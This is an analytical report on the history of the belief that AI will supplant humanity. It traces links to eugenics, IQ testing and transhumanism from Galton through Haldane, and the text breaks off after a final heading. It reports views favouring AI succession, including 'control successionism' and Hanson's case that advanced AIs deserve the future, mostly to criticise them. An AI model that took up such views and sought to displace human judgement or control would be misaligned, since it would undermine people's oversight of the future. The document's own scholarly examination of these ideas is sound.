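# Eugenics, IQ and transhumanism in the history of the belief that AI will supplant humanity

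## The claim and the terms needed to examine it

AI succession means artificial intelligence replacing humans as the beings that hold power on Earth. Some AI researchers, investors and writers expect this to happen, and some of them look forward to it. Their critics trace the belief back through transhumanism and intelligence testing to eugenics. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Eugenics is the programme of improving a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children. Other writers answer that the critics exaggerate these connections, or that the connections have no bearing on whether the belief is true. The history runs from 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler published a newspaper letter about machines as the heirs of mankind, to the end of 2026.

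It is often hard to tell what someone in this debate believes. On 26 June 2025 the *New York Times* published a long interview of Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, by the columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat said that a number of people deeply involved in AI hope it will produce a successor species or a merger of mind and machine, and asked whether this worried Thiel. He then asked Thiel to confirm that he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", then that he didn't know, then started a sentence he didn't finish. When Douthat called this a long hesitation, Thiel replied that the question contained many others. Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive. Thiel said "Yes", and added that he would also like us to "radically solve these problems".

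Jeet Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, prints the whole exchange, including Thiel's yes, and concludes that Thiel and his fellow billionaires "are sick of the human species". The transcript does not support so strong a conclusion. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025), also a critic of Thiel, reports in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that Thiel went on to say people should be able to change their hearts, their minds and their whole bodies, and that he would rather keep his own body than become a program that simulates him. As far as Torres can tell, Thiel does not endorse replacing people with separate AIs. Thiel's pause is poor evidence of any belief about AI, because someone who wants an immortal, rebuilt body has another reason to hesitate over "the human race": the phrase leaves open whether a person so altered still belongs to it.

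### Four claims

Four different claims tend to travel together:

- People can build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain.
- AI succession will happen whatever people choose.
- AI succession would be good.
- An AI takeover is a danger, and people should prevent it.

Even if superintelligence is possible, it may not be dangerous. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the argument for danger also needs the premise that great intelligence does not bring benevolence with it. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant have argued instead that a more rational being better understands what is moral and is better able to act on it. Someone who agrees with them can accept the same forecast and welcome the machines.

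One person can also accept some of the claims and reject others. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an unnamed man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He told her that nobody could now stop superintelligence and that he saw no future for humanity other than permanent rule by AI. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but it was much better than what he feared most, which was that everyone might die. So he thinks superintelligence possible and AI succession inevitable, does not want succession, and regards AI as dangerous. This is a single second-hand remark, but it shows that the views are compatible. *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, which opposes succession, makes the same distinction. It treats as understandable the view of people who think the end of humanity certain and take comfort in the AIs that would carry on, but objects to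 people who say that humans should be happy with that end and choose it.

Writers blur the claims mostly through their choice of words. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) predicts that if AI displaces humanity, the successor will probably be "a more stable, more rational, and less fallible form of intelligence". The adjectives in this forecast are praise, and a reader who accepts the forecast has partly accepted the praise too. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks disputes about AI risk into chains of reasoning and counts how many speakers use each. It includes an argument that AI lowers the risk of extinction because AI-led missions could place human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule. Whether that lowers the risk depends on whether a time capsule counts as survival, which is a question of value.

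Even "replacement" is ambiguous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will take over some or most of the tasks people now do. Those who hold this view are making a prediction about jobs, and they deny that AI will cause human extinction.

### Successionism, transhumanism and the posthuman

Successionism is the view that AI succession would be good or that people should bring it about. *Alignment and succession*, an essay from the blog *No Set Gauge*, credits Andrew Critch with the word and distinguishes two versions. Control successionism holds that human judgement should not steer the future. The essay describes a mild form of this as quite reasonable, since AIs might run some institutions more honestly than human bureaucracies do. Experiential successionism holds that a universe without organic life, in which only AIs felt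 anything, would still have moral worth and could be better than ours.

Writers use the term "successionist" in quite different ways. The journalist Sigal Samuel, quoted in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), applies it to people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct. Teslo distinguishes these people from supporters of "handover", who want humanity to survive under the direction of a benevolent AI. In this report, AI succession means a transfer of power to AI, whether or not humans die out, so supporters of handover are successionists too, though of a much gentler kind. Some statements fit either view. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's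 main system), but he did not say what would happen to humans. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace our species.

Transhumanism is the older and broader idea. Its supporters include people who only want a cure for ageing and people who want to leave biology behind. A posthuman is a being, descended from or made by humans, with capacities far beyond those of any present human. It could be a heavily altered person or a machine that was never a person. Torres argues that Silicon Valley is divided over these two kinds of posthuman. Many of its transhumanists want to become posthuman themselves, and object strongly to building separate machines that would displace humans "like an invasive species let loose on an island".

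Torres nevertheless calls both camps pro-extinctionist, reasoning that posthumans who ran the world would find ordinary humans useless and in the way, and would not keep them for long. That prediction may be right, but a person can want posthumans to exist without wanting humans to disappear. Torres calls this position the "coexistence view" and considers it implausible. Torres also grants that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would probably never say in public that our species should die out. A critic's inference from someone's position is weaker evidence of what that person believes than the person's own statements.

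Mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer, makes the boundary even harder to place. Torres argues that an upload would not be the original person, because anyone could copy the program and the same self cannot be in France and China at once. Torres therefore sees uploading as a death followed by a replacement, while people who reject the argument see an upload as a human being who has gone on living.

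### Eugenics

The British scientist Francis Galton coined "eugenics" in 1883, from the Greek for "well-born". He meant a science of improving human stock, covering every influence that gave "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing (quoted in Koch, *Eugenics*). Robert A. Wilson's *Eugenic Thinking and the Cognitive Sciences* (*Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, 2024) describes eugenics as both a set of ideas and a social movement that led many governments to pass laws. Positive eugenics aimed to increase desirable traits in the next generation, and negative eugenics aimed to reduce undesirable ones.

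Koch doubts that anyone can give an authoritative definition of eugenics, because the meaning has shifted so much since Galton. Sara Goering (2014), in *Eugenics*, contrasts the literal sense, good birth, which nearly every prospective parent wants, with the historical one, which brings to mind selective breeding and Nazi camps.

The choice of definition matters for the argument about AI, because under a wider definition more later ideas count as descendants of eugenics. Wilson's term "eugenic thinking" means sorting people into kinds by the desirable or undesirable traits they are likely to pass on, which covers much more than breeding programmes. Torres stretches the word further with "digital eugenics", the ambition to do away with biology altogether through uploading or autonomous AIs. Such a plan does not influence who has children, so by the narrow definition it is not eugenics, and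 the phrase is an analogy that may be good or bad.

### Why "more evolved" does not mean "better"

Both eugenicists and successionists borrow from Darwin's theory of natural selection. Individuals in a population differ, and they inherit some of their differences. Inherited variants that make individuals more likely to leave offspring in their environment become more common. This process has no goal and does not rank organisms. Tapeworms have no gut because they absorb food inside their host's, and some cave fish have lost their eyes, but both have been evolving for as long as humans have. A biologist can say that one lineage has changed more than another since their common ancestor, or that a variant does well in a certain environment. Neither statement implies that one organism is higher than another, and a variant that does well in one place may die out in another.

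Galton's case for eugenics already had this difficulty. According to *Eugenics, History of*, he argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that natural selection no longer culled the weak in mind and body. He believed that paupers and criminals were multiplying while the most capable people married late and had few children, and that only artificial selection could reverse the decline. Yet by his own account, the people he called unfit were leaving more offspring, which is what fitness means in Darwin's theory. His judgement that the wrong people were having more children came from outside the biology.

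A recent argument about AI takes a similar step from description to value. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson states Darwinian selection in its general form: things that tend to cause later things like themselves, with the same tendency, will spread. He calls those later things descendants, whether or not they have DNA, so the term covers novels and, technically, pebbles knocked along by other pebbles. It also covers future AIs, because they inherit so much of human culture. Hanson then lists which descendants are "most worth indulging", including those likely to reproduce and spread widely, and concludes that advanced AIs look especially worthy. A descendant that spreads widely may carry its ancestors' influence well, but it does not follow that anyone owes it the future. A commenter on the essay replied that people rarely give moral weight to descendants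 as such, and care instead about particular human beings and about humanity.

### What counts as evidence of descent

To say that one idea descends from another is to make a historical claim, and four kinds of evidence can support it.

A citation is the best proof that an author knew an earlier writer's work, but sometimes it proves nothing more, so how the author uses it also has to count. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, paraphrases a passage from Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who also co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. Andreessen therefore knew Marinetti's text and liked its tone. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, reprints the lines among the raw materials from which people might assemble a successionist ideology. But Andreessen's passage also declares that humans will always be the masters of technology,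 which is nearly the opposite of AI succession.

Two movements may overlap because the same person belongs to both or the same body funds both. Overlap shows that ideas could have passed between them, but not that they did. Galton and Darwin, for example, were cousins, but a historian could infer very little from that alone about what either man thought. *Eugenics, History of* presents Galton as one of the first to work out what Darwin's theory meant for society, while Darwin, who shared some of the worry about relaxed selection, at first kept it largely to himself.

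A later writer may reuse an argument together with its premises. Galton argued that the traits that matter are hereditary, that natural selection has stopped favouring them, and that people must therefore select for them deliberately. If a later author uses the same premises in the same way, there is a strong case that the argument descends from Galton's, even without a citation, and a citation strengthens it. Two people can still reach the same argument independently, particularly when both have read Darwin.

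Or two ideas may merely resemble each other. Plato's *Republic*, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes, recommends a state-run mating programme to strengthen the guardian class. Galton's ideas are similar, but the similarity cannot show whether he got them from Plato. Torres's comparison of transhumanists with twentieth-century eugenicists also rests on resemblance, and Torres notes that the eugenicists wanted certain groups within the species to dominate, whereas transhumanists want a new species. Some resemblances are too common to show where an idea came from. Kulveit observes that most large ideologies, including communism, fascism and many fundamentalist religions, contain some story of inevitable progress. A belief in inevitable AI succession resembles all of them, so this resemblance gives no reason to single out eugenics as its source.

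The following sections grade each link in the proposed lineage by these four kinds of evidence. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that a bundle of Silicon Valley ideologies descends from eugenics. Their argument draws on more than one kind of evidence, and its links vary in strength.

### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

If every link in the lineage held, it would explain how people came to believe in AI succession, but the belief might still be true. Judging a belief solely by its source is the genetic fallacy. Kulveit opens the essay by asking why successionist ideas spread, whether or not they are true, and answers that they relieve the discomfort of people who build a technology they know to be dangerous. Kulveit thinks successionism is false but leaves the arguments for that to an appendix. Richard Ngo objected in the comments that it is bad form to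 psychologise opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about the people who warn of AI risk.

The origin of a belief does matter when the only evidence for it is that somebody holds it. A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* appealed to reliabilism, the theory that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. If people at AI laboratories called succession inevitable only because the thought eased their consciences, their agreement would give no one else a reason to expect it. Outsiders would have to weigh the arguments directly.

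The relevance of this history therefore depends on which claim is being examined. Whether people can build a superintelligence is a technical question, and facts about Galton don't help answer it. The inevitability claim depends on what governments and companies are able to refuse. The history is most useful for examining the claim that AI succession would be good, because that claim often needs the premise that more intelligent beings matter more, or have a greater right to the future. If that premise came from eugenics, people may have absorbed it without ever hearing it defended. That is a good reason to ask those who hold it to defend it now, though it could still prove defensible.

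## Eugenics and the measurement of intelligence, 1865–1945

### From animal breeding to human breeding

Charles Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with farmers and pigeon fanciers, who had reshaped their animals by choosing which ones to breed. In a two-part magazine article, *Hereditary Talent and Character* (1865), his cousin Francis Galton proposed doing the same with people. Galton argued that a breeder could control the minds of future generations as well as their bodies. He conceded that nobody had bred an animal for general intelligence, and that he was reasoning by analogy from dogs bred to point or retrieve.

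Galton's evidence was a count of famous relatives. Among 605 notable people who lived between 1453 and 1853, he found 102 family relationships, and of 39 Lord Chancellors, then the most senior judges in England, 13 had kinsmen of great eminence. Galton himself raised the obvious objection that a Chancellor's son also inherits money, schooling and introductions, but he answered that literature, science and the law were largely open to talent. He then guessed that a Chancellor's son was over a thousand times more likely to become Chancellor than the son of equally rich but undistinguished parents. That is the right comparison, but he had collected no figures on the sons of rich, undistinguished parents, so his data could not separate ancestry from upbringing.

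The article already contains both halves of the eugenic programme. Galton imagined a state that examined its young people, matched the ten best men of twenty-five with ten chosen women of twenty-one, gave each couple £5,000 and paid for their children's upbringing. Later eugenicists called this positive eugenics. For the negative half, he divided a generation into two castes: A, selected for natural gifts, and B, "the refuse". Suppose each caste starts with 100 people, and couples raise an average of 2⅔ children to maturity in A and 1⅓ in B, which is roughly what Galton assumed. The next generation has 133 people in A and 67 in B, and the one after that has 178 and 44. B falls from half the population to a third and then a fifth. Galton thought B would vanish in a few generations if it became customary to hurry marriages in A and discourage them in B.

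Galton also ranked races, describing the temperaments of whole peoples from travellers' reports, and wrote that feeble nations were "necessarily giving way before the nobler varieties of mankind". He thought even the nobler varieties were unequal to modern civilisation. He compared living men and women to stray dogs, and the people whom selective breeding might create to pedigree dogs. The hope of a far abler successor to present humanity is therefore as old as eugenics. But the successors Galton imagined would have been human children with human parents, and the link to later hopes for superhuman machines is so far only a resemblance.

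In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton expanded the argument to book length and objected to "pretensions of natural equality", by which he meant the idea that effort and training account for the differences between children. The Spectator's review replied that all human experience is against expecting Shelley's son to be another Shelley. In 1908, Galton thought he had at first relied too much on regulating marriage and paid too little attention to self-interest and to social and religious feeling.

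### Regression to the mean

The caste calculation assumes that every child of caste A belongs in caste A. Galton's own research undermined this. For *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he collected the heights of 930 adult children of 205 couples from family records, for which he had offered prizes. He multiplied each woman's height by 1.08 to put the sexes on one scale, and averaged each couple's heights to get what he called a mid-parent. On average, the children of a given mid-parent were only two-thirds as far from the mean height of 68¼ inches as the mid-parent was.

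A father of 72 inches and a mother of 66⅔ inches, whose height converts to 72, have a mid-parental height 3¾ inches above the mean. Two-thirds of 3¾ is 2½, so their sons should average 70¾ inches and their daughters 65½ after converting back. In *Natural Inheritance* (1889), Galton reckoned that children with only one exceptional parent keep just a third of that parent's advantage.

Regression towards the average does not make each generation more uniform than the last, because children scatter around the height their parents would lead one to expect. In Galton's population, half of the people were within 1.7 inches of the mean, and half of the children of similar mid-parents were within 1.5 inches of their own average. Spreads of this kind combine by adding their squares. The scatter of children around their expected heights contributes 1.5², or 2.25, and the expected heights themselves,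 which have a spread of about 0.8 inches, contribute 0.64. The sum is 2.89, which is 1.7², so the children vary as much as their parents' generation did. Galton also found regression from children to parents, since a man's mid-parent was on average only a third as far from the mean as the man himself. Sons cannot influence their parents' heights, so regression is not a force that pulls families towards the average.

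Galton explained regression by dilution. He thought that a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, whose average is the average of the race, and that this inheritance dilutes the parents' contribution. Geneticists now explain that unusually tall people tend to have had favourable genes and also a favourable upbringing or luck in development, and they pass on the genes but not the luck. Some genetic effects also depend on particular combinations of genes, which break up because each parent passes on only half of their genes.

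Twentieth-century animal breeders condensed the matter into a formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the amount by which the average of the chosen parents exceeds the average of the population they come from. R, the response, is the amount by which their children's average exceeds the population average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. If parents and children resemble each other only through their genes, h² equals the slope that Galton measured. A breeder who took Galton's slope of two-thirds as the heritability, and chose couples averaging 3 inches above the mean height, would expect their children to average 2 inches above it. With a heritability of 0.3, the gain would be 0.9 inches.

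However, families share food and schooling as well as genes, so a slope taken from ordinary families can overstate heritability. Heritability is also specific to one population in one set of conditions. If a government gave every child the same diet, differences in height due to diet would disappear and the heritability of height would rise, even though nobody's genes had changed.

Galton saw part of what this meant for his programme, writing that the law "tells heavily against the full hereditary transmission of any gift", and equally against the transmission of badness. Ordinary couples are so numerous that the ablest of all their children will probably surpass the ablest child of one gifted pair. But selection could still raise the average, and he remained a eugenicist.

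### What Spearman found

Anyone who wanted to breed people for intelligence needed a way to measure it. The British psychologist Charles Spearman supplied a theory of what to measure. In *General Intelligence* (1904), he compared children's school marks, other people's opinions of their cleverness, and their ability to tell apart tones, weights and shades of grey. His subjects included pupils at a village school in Berkshire and boys at an expensive preparatory school. After he allowed for age and measurement error, children who did well on one measure generally did well on the others.

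At the preparatory school, marks in French and English correlated at 0.67, French and mathematics at 0.67, and English and mathematics at 0.64, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If a single factor, g, accounts for all three correlations, then the correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings, where a subject's loading is its correlation with g. Multiplying the two correlations for French and dividing by the third gives the square of its loading. This is 0.67 × 0.67 ÷ 0.64, or 0.70, so the loading is 0.84. The same steps give 0.80 for both English and mathematics. The products of these loadings match the original correlations, since 0.84 × 0.80 is 0.67 and 0.80 × 0.80 is 0.64.

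Three subjects will nearly always fit a single factor, because there are three correlations and three loadings to find. A fourth subject provides the first real test of the idea. Classics should have the same loading whichever other subject we use to calculate it, and Spearman's table gives 0.99 from French, 0.98 from English and 0.88 from mathematics. For telling tones apart, the loadings are 0.78, 0.68 and 0.56. Spearman called the pattern very nearly perfect. The fit is not that close, though chance alone could produce gaps of this size in a sample of a few dozen boys. Modern factor analysis applies the same principle to many tests at once, looking for the loadings that best reproduce the whole table of correlations.

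Spearman also claimed that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination were the same thing. He corrected several estimates of the correlation between them for measurement error, then averaged them to get 1.00. Some of the corrected estimates were above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, so the corrections were adding errors of their own. He cautioned that his theory needed much more evidence before anyone could accept it even as a general principle.

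An article Spearman wrote with Bernard Hart in 1912 connects him with eugenics. They imagined a minimum score for general intelligence as a qualification for voting and, above all, for having children. This is much stronger evidence than his citation of *Inquiries into Human Faculty* (1883), the book in which Galton coined the word "eugenics". Spearman cites it for the design of a set of weights, which proves little more than that he had read Galton.

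### Is g a cause or a summary?

*Essence of g*, in Science News, reports that Spearman took g to reflect a kind of "mental energy". On that view, g is something in the head that causes people to do well or badly on tests. The alternative is that g summarises a pattern in test scores that has many separate causes.

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that Spearman's evidence for a general factor could also arise without one. He made the score on each of ten imaginary tests the total of a set of dice. Two tests correlated if they shared some of the same dice. For example, one test used 20 dice and another 21, with five in common, so their correlation was 5 ÷ √(20 × 21), or 0.24. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 towards several, but none counted towards more than five, so no die acted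 as a general factor. Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys. They then applied Spearman's own criterion, on which a value near 1 indicated a general factor, and got 1.04.

Thomson had chosen the overlaps to produce this result. He concluded only that the mathematics left open whether general ability exists. He later argued that the pattern would arise naturally if each test drew at random on a large stock of mental elements, which he called bonds. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sides with Spearman against this later theory. He argues that if every bond can help with every test, the stock of bonds is already general ability, divided into small pieces. The objection has force, but a stock of thousands of unrelated elements is still very different from a single mental energy. *Measuring mental capacity*, which fits a modern version of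 the bonds model, finds the two models statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different accounts of the brain. Test scores alone therefore cannot show that the brain contains a single quantity that a breeder could increase.

The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone challenged g on different grounds. Many sets of factors describe the same correlations equally well, much as one can describe positions on a map by north and east or by north-east and north-west. In 1938 Thurstone picked the set in which each test depended on as few factors as possible, and reported seven "primary mental abilities", none of them general, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial thinking and memory. Further work showed that these abilities correlated with one another, and Thurstone came to accept that one could extract a general factor from those correlations. Most psychologists now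 combine the two views. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy, with Spearman's general intelligence at the top and more specific abilities below.

### From Binet's scale to the IQ

The first practical intelligence test was made to help French schools decide which children belonged in their new special classes, and had nothing to do with breeding. *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) describes a series of short tasks in order of difficulty. In the easiest, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In another, the child must tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood by sight. Alfred Binet thought judgement was the core of intelligence, and he designed some of the harder tasks to invite absurd answers. He wanted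 to know a child's state at the time of testing, made no prediction about the child's future, and left open whether a backward child could improve.

Binet also said that his scale did not, strictly speaking, measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities cannot be laid end to end as lengths can. It ranked children, which was enough for practical purposes. His best-known protest is a passage in *Les idées modernes sur les enfants* (1909), which Today in Science History quotes in translation. He objected to philosophers who held that a person's intelligence was a fixed quantity, and called this view a "brutal pessimism" with no foundation.

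By then Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon had regrouped the tasks by age, and the 1908 version allowed an examiner to assign a child a mental age, according to DicoPolHiS, a French historical dictionary. *The Binet-Simon Measuring Scale for Intelligence*, a 1911 article, gives the example of a seven-year-old who passes only the tests for age five and below, and is therefore two years behind. But being two years behind matters more at seven than at twelve, so in 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. In 1916 Lewis Terman of Stanford University, who had revised Binet's test for American children, multiplied the result by 100 and called it the intelligence quotient, or IQ. The seven-year-old has an IQ of 5 ÷ 7 × 100, or 71, while a twelve-year-old who is two years behind has an IQ of 83.

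This quotient breaks down for adults. Performance on such tests stops rising with age somewhere in the teens, so a healthy person's quotient would halve between twenty and forty if testers went on dividing by actual age. In 1939 David Wechsler replaced the quotient for adults with a comparison between each person and others of the same age, and testers later adopted this method for children as well. The modern formula is

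IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average score for the age group) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread. Someone one standard deviation above average has an IQ of 115 and has done better than about 84 per cent of the age group. An IQ of 130 means better than about 98 per cent.

An IQ therefore records a person's position in a population. The average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions, and zero on the scale does not mean the absence of intelligence, so it makes no sense to say that a person with an IQ of 140 is twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. If the testers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 767 and 300, and the first would seem two and a half times as intelligent. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit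 are 68° and 50°. It is also not known whether the step from 100 to 115 represents the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 145, because the steps are equal only as multiples of the spread in human scores. This also makes it unclear what an IQ far above every human's would mean, which was a difficulty for later writers on machine intelligence.

### What officials did with the tests

Henry Goddard, the director of research at a New Jersey institution for children then called feeble-minded, came across Binet's tests in Brussels in 1908 and began using them in the United States. Binet had refused to guess at the causes of low intelligence, but Goddard treated it as an inherited defect. His book *The Kallikak Family* (1912) blamed generations of poverty and vice on a single ancestor's affair with a "feeble-minded" woman. His fieldworkers had diagnosed many of the descendants, including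 some who were long dead, from appearance or reputation. In 1917 Goddard reported that about four-fifths of the immigrants from several nationalities whom his assistants had tested at Ellis Island were feeble-minded. The samples were small, and the immigrants had just crossed an ocean in steerage. Goddard himself thought poor surroundings were a more likely cause than heredity in this case.

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the psychologist Robert Yerkes recruited Goddard, Terman and others to design tests for the army. Examiners gave about 1.7 million men either the Alpha test, for those who could read English, or the Beta test, which used pictures and symbols. Some of the Alpha questions were about American brands and sports. According to the published results, the average white recruit had a mental age of about 13. The journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out in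 1922 that the average adult could not be less intelligent than the average adult. Terman had set the adult standard at 16 based on a few hundred Californians, and the army's much larger sample was a reason to correct that standard. People feared that the United States was a nation of children because they treated mental age as an amount of intelligence, when it was a position on a scale.

Carl Brigham of Princeton used the army data in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) to rank "Nordic" Europeans above "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" ones. He also found that immigrants scored higher the longer they had lived in the United States, and those with more than twenty years in the country did about as well as the native-born. The simple explanation is that they had learned English and grown used to American life. Brigham concluded instead that each wave of immigrants had been less intelligent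 than the one before. He withdrew the argument in 1930, writing that existing tests could not support comparisons between national and racial groups, and that his study had been "without foundation".

By then Congress had passed the Immigration Act of 1924. It limited immigration from each European nationality to 2 per cent of the number of its members living in the country in 1890, before most Italians, Poles and Russian Jews had arrived. Historians disagree about how much intelligence tests influenced the act. Leon Kamin argued in 1974 that the psychologists' findings had helped the bill through. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein reviewed the congressional record in 1983 and found very few references to the tests. Congress had also begun restricting immigration before Brigham's book came out. There is a stronger case that eugenics more broadly influenced the act, because the House immigration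 committee had appointed Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office, the movement's main research centre in America, as its expert adviser.

Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, a year before Goddard learned of the tests on his trip to Brussels. The tests then gave officials a number to put in a person's file. Virginia committed Carrie Buck, a foster child of seventeen, to a state institution after she became pregnant. She later said that a relative of her foster parents had raped her. Examiners gave her a mental age of nine on Terman's test. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court allowed the state to sterilise her, by eight votes to one, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The third generation was Buck's daughter Vivian, whom a social worker had judged not quite normal as a baby. Vivian later made her school's honour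 roll, and died at the age of eight. Over the twentieth century American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, about a third of them in California.

In July 1933, within months of taking power, the Nazi government made sterilisation compulsory for people with conditions that it classed as hereditary, including schizophrenia, epilepsy and "congenital feeble-mindedness". To help special courts decide who was feeble-minded, doctors used questionnaires that included arithmetic and general knowledge. Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under this law. Germany's own eugenics movement dated back to the 1890s, but the American influence is well documented. German eugenicists studied the American laws, the 1933 statute resembled a model law that Laughlin had published, and Heidelberg University gave him an honorary doctorate in 1936. From 1939 the regime went from sterilising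 disabled people to killing them, and murdered more than 200,000. Democracies also passed sterilisation laws, including Denmark in 1929 and Sweden in 1934.

### "Race suicide" and the opponents of eugenics

Much of the public argument for these policies used the vocabulary of natural selection. In 1901 the American sociologist Edward Ross wrote of "race suicide", meaning that a people could die out by having fewer children than its competitors. President Theodore Roosevelt used the phrase to scold prosperous couples who kept their families small. Like Galton, both men considered the people who were leaving the fewest descendants to be the fittest.

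Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, was one of the fiercest critics of eugenics. In 1912 he called it "the meddlesome interference of an arrogant, scientific priestcraft". The anthropologist Franz Boas argued that eugenicists attributed the effects of upbringing and poverty to heredity. In Britain the Liberal politician Josiah Wedgwood fought the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which let the authorities confine people they judged defective, and the writer G. K. Chesterton attacked the whole movement in *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922). Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930, and the House of Commons rejected a bill for voluntary sterilisation the following year. Several biologists, including J. B. S. Haldane, Hermann Muller and Julian Huxley, rejected the movement's racial and class prejudices but kept some of its hopes.

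Some of the strongest criticism of sterilisation was mathematical. Goddard believed that feeble-mindedness came from a single recessive gene, so that only people with two copies were affected. If so, most copies would be in healthy carriers, whom sterilisation would not reach. In 1917 the geneticist R. C. Punnett calculated that if every affected person in each generation were sterilised, cutting the rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 would take about 22 generations, or more than five centuries. The statistician R. A. Fisher, a committed eugenicist, replied in 1924 that the early reductions mattered most. On Punnett's assumptions, the number of cases would indeed fall by about 17 per cent in the first generation. Both men relied on a false premise, since no single gene accounts for low intelligence.

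### What psychologists now accept

The tests have outlasted the policies because their scores help predict school grades and job performance. A task force of the American Psychological Association, led by Ulric Neisser, reported in 1996 that IQ correlates at about 0.5 with school grades. That accounts for a quarter of the variation in grades, and the rest has other causes, such as effort, interest and teaching. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues put the correlation with job performance at about 0.3, after finding that earlier researchers had over-corrected their data. Correlations of this size are useful for making forecasts about groups, but only rough ones about individuals. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* notes that more specific abilities improve forecasts beyond what general intelligence provides.

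Average intelligence test scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, by around three points a decade, instead of declining as eugenicists had predicted. They should have fallen if the less able were having more children and intelligence was as fixed as Goddard thought. The rise was far too fast to be genetic. Psychologists still disagree about its causes, though schooling, nutrition and familiarity with tests are among the likelier ones, and in some countries it has since stopped or reversed. A small genetic decline could have occurred at the same time, but environmental effects would have outweighed it.

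Most specialists also reject the step from scores to a natural ranking of races. Average scores differ between some groups, and IQ is substantially heritable within the populations that researchers have studied most, but heritability within groups does not explain the differences between them. In the standard illustration, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970, handfuls of seed from one mixed sack are sown in two plots, one with rich soil and one with poor. Plants in the same plot get the same treatment, so all differences in their height are genetic and heritability is 100 per cent. Yet the difference in average height between the plots is due entirely to the soil. A few researchers, most prominently Arthur Jensen, have argued that genes account for part of the gap between black and white Americans' scores. Neisser's task force found no good explanation for the gap and no direct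 support for a genetic one.

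## From eugenics to the word transhumanism, 1923–1962

Galton expected better-chosen marriages to produce more capable people. In the 1920s some British scientists and writers began to imagine other ways of producing them, and the beings they described resembled human offspring less and less.

### Haldane and birth outside the womb

On 4 February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society. In the published version, *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), he mocked the usual eugenic prophecy, in which an official who is part policeman, part priest and part procurer sends citizens to breed with partners chosen by a sort of medical board. Plato had thought of officially arranged breeding 2,300 years earlier. Haldane expected eugenists to achieve their aims through ectogenesis, the growing of embryos outside the womb.

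He described it through an imaginary essay by "a rather stupid undergraduate" 150 years in the future. In the essay, two scientists produce the first ectogenetic child in 1951, using an ovary from a woman who had been in an aeroplane accident. Their successors learn to keep an ovary alive for twenty years, take an egg from it every month, and turn nine eggs in ten into babies. By 1968 France is producing 60,000 children a year this way, and by the undergraduate's time fewer than 30 per cent of children in Britain are born of women.

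On these figures one ovary yields 216 children, and about 5,600 ovaries would supply France's 60,000 a year, so the selectors could choose only the most exceptional women in the country. The selection differential in the breeder's equation would be far greater than any marriage scheme could achieve. Haldane did not do this calculation, but it explains why his undergraduate reports startling progress in every generation, from more first-class music to fewer convictions for theft.

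The undergraduate adds that without ectogenesis civilisation would have collapsed, because the "less desirable" were having more children. Galton had the same fear and proposed selective breeding as the remedy. It is unclear whether Haldane believed the argument, since he gave it to a stupid student. In his own voice he said only that selective breeding might one day change a nation's character as quickly as its institutions, and he imagined election posters promising voters' great-grandchildren a prehensile tail.

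Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus* (1924) that governments would control any such power. He suspected that officials would breed an obedient population, come to treat opposition to the government as proof of imbecility, and sterilise rebels. Haldane partly agreed. He thought the future was hopeful only if people could adjust their morality to their powers.

### Bernal's mechanical men

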